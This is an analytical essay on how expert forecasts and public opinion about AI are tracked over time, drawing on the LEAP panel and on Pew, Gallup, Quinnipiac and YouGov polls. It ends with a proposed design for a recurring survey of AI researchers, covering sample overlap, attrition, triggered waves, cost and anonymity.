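Wave 8 used such a vote for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Members estimated the chance that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen. The median answers were 80% and 2050 among experts, and 80% and 2047 among superforecasters. LEAP's organizers have promised at least three years of surveys. A panel in 2050 would probably consist mostly of people who have not joined yet, so forecasters have to predict who will be voting as well as what AI will be able to do.

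The definition of the system also varies. In the question itself, the system had to beat professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary instead describes a system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of such tasks. A later survey that used the footnote's definition would apply a different threshold and probably get a later forecast date.

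### Questions that events have answered

In Wave 2, members forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. The median expert gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, with the middle half of the experts between 30% and 81% for 2040. At the time of the survey, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. In November 2026, fourteen months after the survey closed, an AI-assisted proof settled another, the Riemann hypothesis.

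That leaves little point in asking about 2040 again. Everyone who follows the news would now answer close to 100%, and the panel's median would jump by 40 points. Part of the jump would reflect something members had learned about AI, but its size would depend only on how far the old median had been from certainty. A member who had said 95% would seem to have learned almost nothing, while one who had said 10% would seem to have learned a great deal. After that, the question couldn't measure any further change in either member's beliefs.

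According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many members with low forecasts noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears before awarding a prize, which they said made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible. If an award is what counts, the earliest date is late 2028, and the 2027 question will resolve as "no" even though the mathematics was finished in 2026. Some of the 10% forecasts for 2027 may therefore have reflected the prize rules more than what members expected of AI.

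The old answers are now useful only for showing who forecast well. If the proof counts for 2030, a member who said 50% for that year has a squared error of 0.25, while one who said 10% has a squared error of 0.81. Murphy and colleagues hope to learn whether people who forecast the near future accurately hold different views about the distant future. They will need many questions like this, because people who are always optimistic about AI also score well on a single surprise.

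Other LEAP questions became outdated even faster. In Wave 4, at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Any member who forecast a lower score for 2030 has to raise that forecast. A reader of the post noted that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the section's 15 problems, so the result depended on a few problems worth nearly seven points each.

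The Mythos result almost did the same to a Wave 8 question. The median expert expected the best model to manage 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

In Wave 5, members predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's test of forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. The Institute published these answers in February 2026, and a model matched the superforecasters in July.

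Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complained that the Institute's summary called superforecasters the most "bullish" group and left out their reasons. Many of those who gave early dates thought the test favoured machines, because it compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024, includes many questions on topics such as weather and share prices, and gives AI developers a fresh attempt every two weeks. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in this, but the complaint is sound. An early date from someone who thinks the test is easy doesn't show that they expect AI to advance quickly, and if they move the date, they may only have changed their mind about the test.

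LEAP loses questions over time, much as a panel loses members, and the losses are far from random. The questions that events have overtaken are mostly those on which AI advanced faster than members expected. The remaining questions include the share of electricity that AI will use in 2040 and the share of drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, which change slowly regardless of what AI can do. If the organizers compare only the questions still open a few years from now, they will tend to find that their experts were about right and had little reason to change their minds.

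## What do recurring surveys of the public show about concern over AI?

Pollsters of the general public have repeated their questions about AI more consistently than LEAP's organizers have, though they rarely report results for the same people twice. Long series are still scarce. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* reports that researchers at Purdue University have collected about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Yet Our World in Data (2026) counts two recurring YouGov surveys, one on job automation and one on whether robots will surpass human intelligence, among the few sources that show trends.

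The clearest American series on concern comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the results of all six waves, in percent:

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
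| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

In Pew's surveys, concern over AI has jumped once, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed within two points of 52% since. Two changes in Pew's method might have produced a false jump, but neither happened during the rise. The 2021 question opened with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew had dropped that wording by December 2022, but concern was only one point higher than in 2021. Everyone answered online until June 2024, and since then a few people have answered by telephone. Concern was 52% in the last survey before that change and 51% in the first one after it.

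The December 2022 wave began twelve days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the launch had not alarmed many people by then. GPT-4 and the two open letters about AI risk came before the next wave, and the table can't show how much each affected concern.

The flat trend since 2023 is harder to interpret. Pew asks people whether their concern or excitement is stronger, so someone who was uneasy about AI in 2023 and is frightened of it now gives the same answer both times. The concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026, as Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, but the ratio had already passed five to one in August 2023.

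### Single polls from a standing panel

The 3,488 people who answered in June 2026, in the panel's 195th wave, all belonged to Pew's American Trends Panel, a pool of adults whom Pew recruited at random, mostly by mail. Pew mostly uses the panel as a source of samples. It questions a few thousand members, weights their answers to match the adult population, and publishes the result as a snapshot. Many of the June 2026 respondents had presumably answered in earlier years too, but the published trend doesn't link each person's answers across waves.

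NORC's AmeriSpeak panel works similarly. The Associated Press and NORC used it to question 2,140 adults about AI in September 2026, and NORC used it during 2025 for separate short polls on AI use. Gallup also has its own panel.

This practice saves money, but it exposes the results to panel conditioning and attrition, and it doesn't show who changed their mind. NORC found little sign of conditioning in its AmeriSpeak panel. Methodologists worry about attrition because people who dislike technology may be quicker to quit an online panel, and weighting by age or education won't fully correct for their absence. Pew used to give tablets and data plans to members without home internet and now interviews some members by phone, which should help. If people who dislike technology still leave more often, Pew's figures understate concern.

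Quinnipiac University provides an outside check on panel surveys because it calls randomly generated phone numbers and so questions new people each time. Its respondents haven't taken its earlier surveys, and nobody can drop out between waves.

### Three pollsters on jobs

Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac have each asked more than once whether AI will reduce the number of jobs in the United States. The latest figures are in the Pew list above, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Quinnipiac University (2026).

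| Pollster | Sample | Expected fewer jobs before | Expect fewer jobs now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Standing panel | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | Standing panel | 73% (2025) | 79% (May 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | New phone sample | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |

The levels of concern differ, partly because the questions do. Pew asks about the next 20 years and Gallup about the next ten. Concern rose in all three surveys, which is much better evidence of a real increase than the same rise in one survey would be. Answering many questions about AI could have affected Pew's panel members, and the mix of people who answer Quinnipiac's calls could have changed, but neither problem would explain the rise in the other survey. The three could still share an error, for instance if people who are relaxed about AI have become less willing to answer any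 pollster, but that seems unlikely to explain a rise of this size.

YouGov's figures seem to contradict the rise in other surveys. The share of employed Americans who thought AI would cut the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). But most of the rise elsewhere came later, and Gallup's figure also dipped in 2025, from 75% to 73%. YouGov also asked about people's own industries, and people can expect AI to destroy jobs in general but think their own trade is safe. The share of workers who worry about losing their own job or hours stayed at 34% or 35% in all four YouGov readings from July 2023 to June 2025.

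### Why Gallup's line dips and Pew's doesn't

Gallup and Bentley University also ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share who answered "more harm" was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Pew's figure was 52%, 50% and 52% in the same years. Gallup's nine-point dip is too big to be noise in surveys of this size (it questioned 3,270 adults in 2026), but Pew's two-point dip could easily be noise.

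Pew and Gallup both recruit their panels at random, so the difference between their results more likely comes from the wording. Someone can feel more worried than excited and still think that the harms and benefits balance. Gallup's middle answer is also more popular, with 52% choosing it in 2026 against 37% for Pew's, so more of Gallup's respondents may be close to changing their answer when the news improves. YouGov (2026) let people choose as many feelings as they liked, and 54% chose "cautious" while 47% chose "concerned". Pew's question doesn't offer "cautious", so some of those people must be counted as concerned.

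The starting year affects the apparent trend as much as the question wording does. Both series are flat from 2023 to 2026, but negative views in Gallup's rose eight points from 2025 to 2026. Gallup based its headline about Americans cooling toward AI on that one-year change.

Among adults under 30, the change is real on either comparison. The share seeing more harm than good went from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Some of the rise could come from turnover, as people turn 30 and others turn 18, but only about a twelfth of the group is replaced each year. Even if none of the people who left between 2025 and 2026 had seen more harm than good and all the new 18-year-olds did, turnover would have raised the share from 36% to only about 44%. The sample of young adults is much smaller than the full sample. If each wave included 450 of them, the 11-point rise from 2025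 to 2026 would have a margin of error of at least six points.

### Too fast, according to most people

Survey results are most uniform on questions about the pace of AI. In the September 2026 AmeriSpeak poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press). Seven months earlier, Pew had found 63% saying "too quickly" (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

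The match between Pew's 63% and the AmeriSpeak poll's 64% is partly luck. Pew offered a "not sure" answer, which 16% chose, while 19% chose "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Among respondents who expressed a view, 75% said "too quickly" in Pew's survey and 65% did in the AmeriSpeak poll. Concern about pace may therefore have been lower in September, or people who would have said "not sure" may mostly pick the reassuring answers when they have to choose. Telling these explanations apart would require putting each version of the question to a random half of the same sample.

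Other pollsters have found similar levels of concern. Fox News found six in ten registered voters saying the use of AI was moving too quickly, and YouGov (2026) found 71% saying AI was advancing too fast in a poll of 9–11 May 2026. Because these polls asked different questions within a short period, they don't yet show whether the share is growing.

### Is it 27%, 43% or 73% who fear extinction?

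Headlines about public opinion on AI vary most on the most extreme risk. YouGov has the longest usable series, asking how concerned people are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In spring 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% on 20 November 2023 (YouGov, 2023), 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025.

YouGov's article on the June 2025 survey reported that concern had increased since March, but the increase only returned the figure to its November 2023 level. The June survey had 1,112 respondents and a margin of error of about four points. If March's margin was similar, a change between the two surveys must exceed about 5.7 points to be distinguishable from noise, and the six-point increase is only just above that. The share who were *very* concerned fell from 19% to 18% to 16% between spring 2023 and June 2025, so there is no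 sign here of a growing group of very concerned people.

YouGov draws its samples from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Roser excludes such polls, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas Pew found 3% using its randomly recruited panel. Bias from opt-in sampling distorts a trend only if it changes between surveys. It may have changed here, because the 2025 survey covered adult citizens, while the 2023 surveys covered all adults.

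In March 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41% of respondents were concerned. Since AI is a technology, at least as many people should be concerned about this as about AI alone ending the human race. Either fear of extinction from AI had not risen since the previous June, or people are less likely to think of AI when the question doesn't mention it.

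Quinnipiac's poll of September 2026 found much more concern. In it, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", which Roser adds up to 73%. The wording explains a good part of the gap, since a threat to survival is less severe than the end of the human race and "could potentially" hedges twice. But Quinnipiac also called random phone numbers, whereas YouGov surveyed volunteers online, and the Quinnipiac poll came fifteen months after YouGov's last reading on AI. These two polls are not enough to tell how much of the 30-point difference is a real rise in concern.

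A third version asks what people expect. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Jain (2026) notes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. So only about 7% of those who thought extinction likely treated AI as a top issue, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did. That makes it difficult to take the 27% as a considered forecast, since people who actually expected extinction would surely rank it above issues such as petrol prices.

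The newest polls may show a change that does not yet appear in the older series. In a YouGov survey of 18–21 September 2026, published as *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Pew's latest data are from June.

### When the sample changes

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how people regard other minds, ran its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey in 2021, 2023 and 2024. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey as longitudinal, but the 2023 wave used a new sample, which makes it a repeated cross-section. Excluding people with no opinion, support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The 2024 wave had 1,099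 respondents, so the eight-point rise is probably more than sampling noise.

In 2024 the institute also asked the same questions of 1,510 people from Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found that the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. On Prolific, 57% supported the ban. If the institute had moved its survey to Prolific to save money, it would have reported a five-point fall in support since 2023, while its usual source showed a four-point rise.

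Weighting the Prolific sample would not have brought its results into line with those of the usual AIMS sample. The Prolific respondents were more liberal, better educated and far more used to AI (64% had talked with a robot or AI, against 29% in the usual sample), but these differences accounted for only about 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI. Adjusting for them widened the gap in how much of a mind people attribute to AI. The comparison doesn't show which sample is closer to the truth, because the usual AIMS sample comes from commercial panels such as Ipsos's iSay and Dynata, which people also sign up for.

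Ipsos runs a yearly international survey, the AI Monitor, in which the list of countries can change. In 2025, an average of 53% of people across 30 countries said that products and services using AI made them nervous, and 52% said they were excited by them, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. In 2026, the average for nervousness was 50% across 32 countries. If the only change was the addition of two countries, those two would have to average about 5% nervous to explain the drop, or roughly 20% if rounding accounts for as much of it as possible. A small but real decline is more likely, unless Ipsos also swapped other countries. Stanford HAI (2026) gives the 2025 average for nervousness as 52%, which would make the decline two points instead of three.

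Tracking a single country avoids the problem with the global average. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in Britain 62% were nervous about AI in 2026 and 29% were excited. Comparing these figures with earlier British ones shows how opinion there has changed.

### The same people, before and after

No published study appears to have followed the same members of the public across a major AI release. Baumann and colleagues surveyed the Swiss public before and after ChatGPT's launch but questioned different people each time, and LEAP's public members joined in 2025. For *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2024) asked Americans how much they support or oppose developing AI, weekly from 2020 through 2022 and later daily, which is often enough to date a sudden shift. In 82 weeks, average support never fell below the midpoint of the scale. This is compatible with the concern in Pew's table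 because people can support a technology that worries them, so a fall in support and a rise in concern would not measure the same thing.

Following individuals could also show whether using AI makes people less worried about it. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans using AI at least weekly in everyday life rose from 26% to 37%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 27% of weekly users expected AI to have a negative effect on society, against 47% of everyone, which implies about 56% of the rest. If using AI caused this whole difference, the 11-point rise in users should have lowered the national figure by about three points. Instead, Gallup's measure of perceived harm rose by eight points from 2025 to 2026. AI users may have been more optimistic to begin with, or using AI may reassure people but other news outweighed the effect. NORC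 could check how views changed among AmeriSpeak members who started using AI during 2025, if enough of them answered the questions on both AI use and attitudes.

Outside researchers have less data to work with. AP-NORC offers public-use files, and anyone can download data from the Sentience Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* page. Researchers can match a person's answers across waves only if that person keeps the same code in each file, and AIMS has no returning respondents.

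Pew is best placed to study the 14-point jump in concern because its panel was running before and after it. Comparing the answers of members surveyed in both December 2022 and the following summer could show how many moved from the middle answer to the concerned one, and how many moved the other way. Comparing those members with people who joined in between would provide a check on panel conditioning. Nobody appears to have published this analysis.

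## How should a recurring survey of beliefs about AI risk be designed?

The organizers of a recurring survey have to decide how many people from one wave to question again in the next. Returning respondents show change more precisely, while new ones keep the sample in line with a changing field. Suppose each of two waves has n respondents, a share P of them answer both times, answers have a standard deviation of s, and returning respondents' two answers have a correlation of r. The variance of the change in the average is then

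(2s² / n)(1 − Pr)

Each wave's average has a variance of s²/n, so two separate samples give 2s²/n. Overlap then reduces this by the fraction Pr.

Suppose 500 researchers per wave estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and a correlation of 0.7 between waves.

| Share who answer both waves | Standard error of the change (points) | Smallest change that stands out from noise (points) |
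|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 2.5 |
| Half | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| All | 0.69 | 1.4 |

Two new samples would need about 1,670 people each to match the full panel's precision. The panel's advantage depends on r, the correlation between the same people's answers in two waves, which nobody appears to have published for AI risk. If r were 0.4, surveying the same people in both waves would reduce the standard error only to 0.98.

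When half the sample overlaps, analysts can cut the standard error from 1.02 to 0.86 by giving more weight to the people who answered twice. But this assumes that the answers of returning and new respondents estimate the same change, which is doubtful in a field with many newcomers.

Overlap is a disadvantage if the organizers want to estimate the average level of concern over several waves. Across two waves, that average has a standard error of 0.63 with separate samples and 0.82 with a full panel, because asking the same people again adds less information than asking new people.

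### What dropouts and practice take back

Panels lose members over time. LEAP kept at least 66% of its experts and superforecasters over nine months. If a panel of 500 kept 66%, 330 people would remain, and the standard error of the estimated change would rise from 0.69 to 0.85. That is still lower than the standard error from two new samples of 500. With a correlation of 0.7 between waves, the panel would have to lose 70% of its members before its estimate became noisier than the one from new samples.

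Bias is a bigger threat than noise, and a larger panel reduces only noise. If worry rose three points more among people who left the panel than among those who stayed, losing a third of the panel would hide one point of the rise. The typical total error would then be √(0.85² + 1²), or 1.3 points, which is no better than with new samples. One point of bias from panel conditioning would have the same effect. New samples have biases too, such as from changes in which researchers reply, so the organizers need a way to check each kind of sample against the other.

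People who skip a wave and come back can also distort the average. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) warns that averaging whoever answered the European Central Bank's forecaster survey can create artificial jumps in the combined forecast, and it develops Bayesian rules for such cases. A simpler safeguard, which Engelberg and colleagues recommend, is to publish a second average that includes only a fixed set of respondents.

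### Rotating panels and split panels

The US Current Population Survey, the source of the monthly unemployment rate, uses a rotating panel. It surveys each household for four months, leaves it out for eight, then surveys it for four more. About three quarters of the sample therefore carries over from one month to the next, and half from one year to the next. In *Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*, Cantwell describes rotation as a compromise that keeps some of the precision of full overlap with less burden on respondents.

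A split panel follows the same people over time and also surveys a new sample in each wave. In 2020, the American National Election Study interviewed a new sample and reinterviewed people from its 2016 sample. Hillygus and Snell note that the study is one of three major American surveys that now have a panel component, and that following the same people helps researchers study causes better than a single cross-section does. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues and the 2022 ESPAI were effectively small split panels, though they were not called that.

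A rotating panel spreads the work of answering more fairly, but a split panel, which keeps some members throughout, suits AI researchers better. Their AI timelines may take a decade to shift, and members of a rotating panel leave long before then.

### A design for AI researchers

Suppose the organizers survey 600 panel members and 600 new respondents once a year. They would first publish a rule for who gets an invitation, such as everyone who published at ESPAI's six venues in the previous year. If they later added a venue, they would record which respondents qualified only through it, so that analysts could still calculate results under the original rule. Otherwise, analysts could mistake a change in the invitation list for a change in opinion.

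LEAP's organizers also published their sources, but their lists would be harder to rebuild. Murphy and colleagues expanded the industry list from 561 names to 1,640 and invited another 172 people whom earlier invitees had recommended.

Every respondent should answer the same five or six core questions each year, including the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2050 and of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100. The core should use fixed calendar years and leave out any question that one new model or mathematical proof could settle.

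Other questions could change with the news, as long as the survey stays short. According to *Three-Form Split Questionnaire Design for Panel Surveys* (2020), the burden of long, repeated questionnaires is one of the main reasons people drop out. In a three-form design, everyone answers the core and two of three blocks of other questions. With a core of six questions and three blocks of six, each person answers 18 questions instead of 24. A third of the sample answers each pair of blocks, so analysts can still see how answers to any two questions relate.

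The organizers would change a core question only if events had made it false or meaningless. For one wave, half of the new sample would get the new wording and half the old, while panel members kept the wording they had answered before. The difference between the two halves' answers estimates the effect of the new wording. With 300 people in each half, this estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the test would miss small effects.

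Each change also adds uncertainty to every later comparison with the old series. After three changes, the combined standard error would be about 2.8 points, which is larger than many of the shifts the survey is meant to detect. Small edits and changes to background figures in the questionnaire also count, so each edited version should have its own label in the published data.

Three weeks after the annual wave, 200 randomly chosen panel members would answer the core questions again, to show how reliable the answers are. If the correlation between the two sets of answers were 0.8, 200 people would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.05. If major news broke during those weeks, the organizers would have to discard the result and try again later.

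Asking a question twice in one sitting would be cheaper than asking it in two, but it probably wouldn't work well in ESPAI or LEAP. *Design, Evaluation, and Analysis of Questionnaires for Survey Research* mentions repeating questions after 25 minutes, with similar questions in between, but ESPAI takes only about 15 minutes. LEAP's surveys are long enough, but people who have just written a paragraph defending a number will probably remember it.

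The organizers would hold back a random group of panel members. If 800 people joined, for example, they would ask 200 of them nothing about AI for two years, then give those 200 the survey for the first time alongside the regular members. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference between them would point to panel conditioning. Comparing the panel with the new sample can't show this as clearly, since people who join a panel may differ from people who answer once.

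Comparing a held-back group of 200 people with the other 600 again gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the comparison would detect only conditioning of roughly three points or more. People in the held-back group might also lose interest while they waited, so the organizers could send them a short questionnaire on another topic, as in the dual randomized survey.

### Short waves after major events

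LEAP's ninth wave shows why it helps to have a questionnaire ready. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count towards the forecast question, because the models were already out.

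The organizers had a nearly perfect baseline because the members had just estimated catastrophic risk. But the next wave opened on 16 June with questions about the possible benefits of AI. Adding three risk questions could have shown how far estimates moved within a few weeks of the directive.

Organizers who decide when to run an extra wave after seeing the news may pick the events that seem most likely to have changed minds, and publish only the results that show a change. They should therefore publish rules in advance that define which events trigger an extra wave, such as a government withdrawing a leading model or an AI-related accident killing at least 50 people. The rules should also set the questions, the deadline for sending them, and the maximum number of extra waves per year, and commit the organizers to publishing every result.

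Each wave triggered by an event could go to a random third of the 600 panel members. With 200 people and a correlation of 0.7 between waves, the standard error of the change would be about 1.1 points. The organizers should also run one wave on a random date when nothing notable has happened. If answers change as much then as after the events, the events probably didn't cause the changes.

Two of the biases that Bertoli and colleagues describe need special care here. One arises when people with private information act on it before an event. A panel of AI researchers may include employees who knew about a model months before its release, so the organizers should report the results with and without people from the company involved. The other arises when a frightening event distorts how people answer. A second short wave a month after an AI disaster would show whether the rise in concern had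 lasted.

Triggered waves suit LEAP better than they suit an annual survey. An annual survey's last wave may have been ten months before the event, so any change since then would include the effects of ten months of other news. The random-date wave helps only a little, because it may also fall long before the event.

### What ESPAI and LEAP plan to do

| Part of the design | Error it addresses | ESPAI | LEAP |
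|---|---|---|---|
| Published invitation rule | Change in who is eligible | Yes | Sources published, but lists later expanded |
| Lasting panel | Change in who answers | Tried in 2022, no published results | Yes |
| New sample each wave | Panel growing out of date | Yes | None announced |
| Fixed core | Change in questions | Nearly all questions | One question repeated so far, more planned |
| Old and new wording together | Wording effects | Done for some changes | Wording experiments planned |
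| Quick repeat | Unreliable answers | None announced | None announced |
| Held-back group | Panel conditioning | Not needed for new samples | None announced |
| Triggered waves | Event-timing confound | None announced | None announced |

The two surveys have nearly opposite strengths, and both could be improved without starting over. ESPAI could add a panel by asking its next respondents for permission to contact them every year. LEAP mostly needs repeated questions and new members. Murphy and colleagues plan to repeat "many" of their questions, and say they might repeat the Millennium Prize forecast, for example, after a year. They also plan to monitor whether attrition is biasing the results, which will be hard without a new sample for comparison.

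They also plan to study whether feedback on accuracy improves members' later forecasts. If everyone gets this feedback at once, they won't be able to separate its effect from the effect of the news. Giving it to a random half of members first would solve this problem at almost no cost.

AI Impacts has suggested a useful addition, offering some people much more than the usual $50 to see whether their answers differ. If a random tenth of invitees were offered $200 and far more of them replied, the difference in their answers would give some evidence about the views of people who normally ignore the survey. None of the parts in the table measures those views.

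Other surveys that have been or could be repeated serve different purposes. AI Digest has repeated its forecasting survey for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Its short-range questions are easy to score, but anyone can take it, so the mix of respondents may change from year to year. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study that used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Anonymity limits pressure to conform, but the method deliberately changes people's beliefs, so anyone repeating the study to track opinion should compare only the first rounds.

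### Cost, fatigue and anonymity

At $50 per annual questionnaire and $20 for each short one, respondents in this design would cost about $80,000 a year:

- $60,000 for the annual wave of 1,200 people
- $4,000 for the quick repeat
- $12,000 for three short waves of 200 people
- $4,000 to keep in touch with the held-back group

ESPAI's payments to respondents came to roughly $100,000 in 2023, not counting staff time, which could easily have cost more. LEAP pays much more per person. If 260 experts complete a full year at $2,000 each, their pay comes to $520,000. That buys far more thought about each answer, but it would also cover about five years of respondent payments under ESPAI's design.

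A panel also needs funding for every later wave. According to the National Academies, budget cuts shortened the 1986 and 1987 panels of the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a large American household survey, from eight waves to seven. A missing wave can't be filled in later, because people can't reliably say what they believed two years ago. With a tight budget, it is better to ask fewer people fewer questions every year than to run an ambitious survey that stops after its second wave.

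The demand on respondents constrains a survey as much as money does. NIMLAS (2026), a review of attrition research by a network based at the University of Michigan, divides the causes of attrition into failures to locate people, to contact them and to persuade them to take part. AI researchers can be hard to locate because they often change employers, so panel members should give a personal address when they join.

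Reminders help reach panel members, and they roughly doubled the 2022 ESPAI's response rate. Persuading people to stay mostly requires asking for less of their time. LEAP's monthly surveys take the median expert almost nine hours a year, while this design would take most panel members less than half an hour.

Anonymity is harder to protect in a panel than in a single survey, because the organizers need a code that links each person's answers across rounds. Suppose the published data include three types of employer, four regions, two genders and five levels of experience. These make 120 combinations, with an average of five people each in a panel of 600, but many would contain only one person. A colleague could identify that person and follow their views for years. Written explanations add to the risk, and Murphy and colleagues are still looking for ways to display members' reasons without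 compromising privacy.

The organizers could give the list of names to a separate institution, publish only broad categories, and let outside researchers see individual answers under a confidentiality agreement. These steps would make the results harder for others to check, but weak protection would harm both the respondents and the data. Researchers who fear that an employer might recognize them may understate their concern about AI risk, and if that fear grows, the survey could show falling concern when people are only becoming more careful about what they say.

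### Why track unreliable forecasts?

A serious objection is that this precision doesn't matter if experts are bad at predicting AI, and there is plenty of evidence that they are. AI Impacts concedes that researchers' forecasts disagree so widely that the typical one must be quite inaccurate. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. According to Murphy and colleagues, both groups had substantially underestimated AI progress, and people's accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate with their long-term beliefs.

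AI systems have strengthened the objection. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Someone who only wants to know when AI will reach some level of ability may soon have little reason to survey a thousand researchers. It is still unclear how well AI forecasters do on less traditional questions.

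AI Impacts defends surveys of beliefs about AI with two arguments. The first is that they have disproved the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried about it. The second is that policy always rests on somebody's guesses about the future, so it is better to hear the guesses of well-informed people. Both are good reasons to run a survey once, but they don't show why anyone should pay to measure how the answers change.

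The better argument for tracking beliefs is that they matter even when they are wrong. Researchers' beliefs affect what they work on, which employers they will join and what they tell governments. Politicians and journalists already claim that experts are becoming more alarmed, and someone has to be able to check this. That requires asking the experts, because even an AI system that predicted catastrophes perfectly would not show what experts believe.

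This argument justifies only modest precision. Few decisions would change if the average estimate of catastrophic risk rose from 5% to 6%, and halving the standard error takes four times as many respondents. Once the survey can detect a change of two or three percentage points, extra money would be better spent on the quick repeat, the held-back group or higher payments for people who rarely reply.
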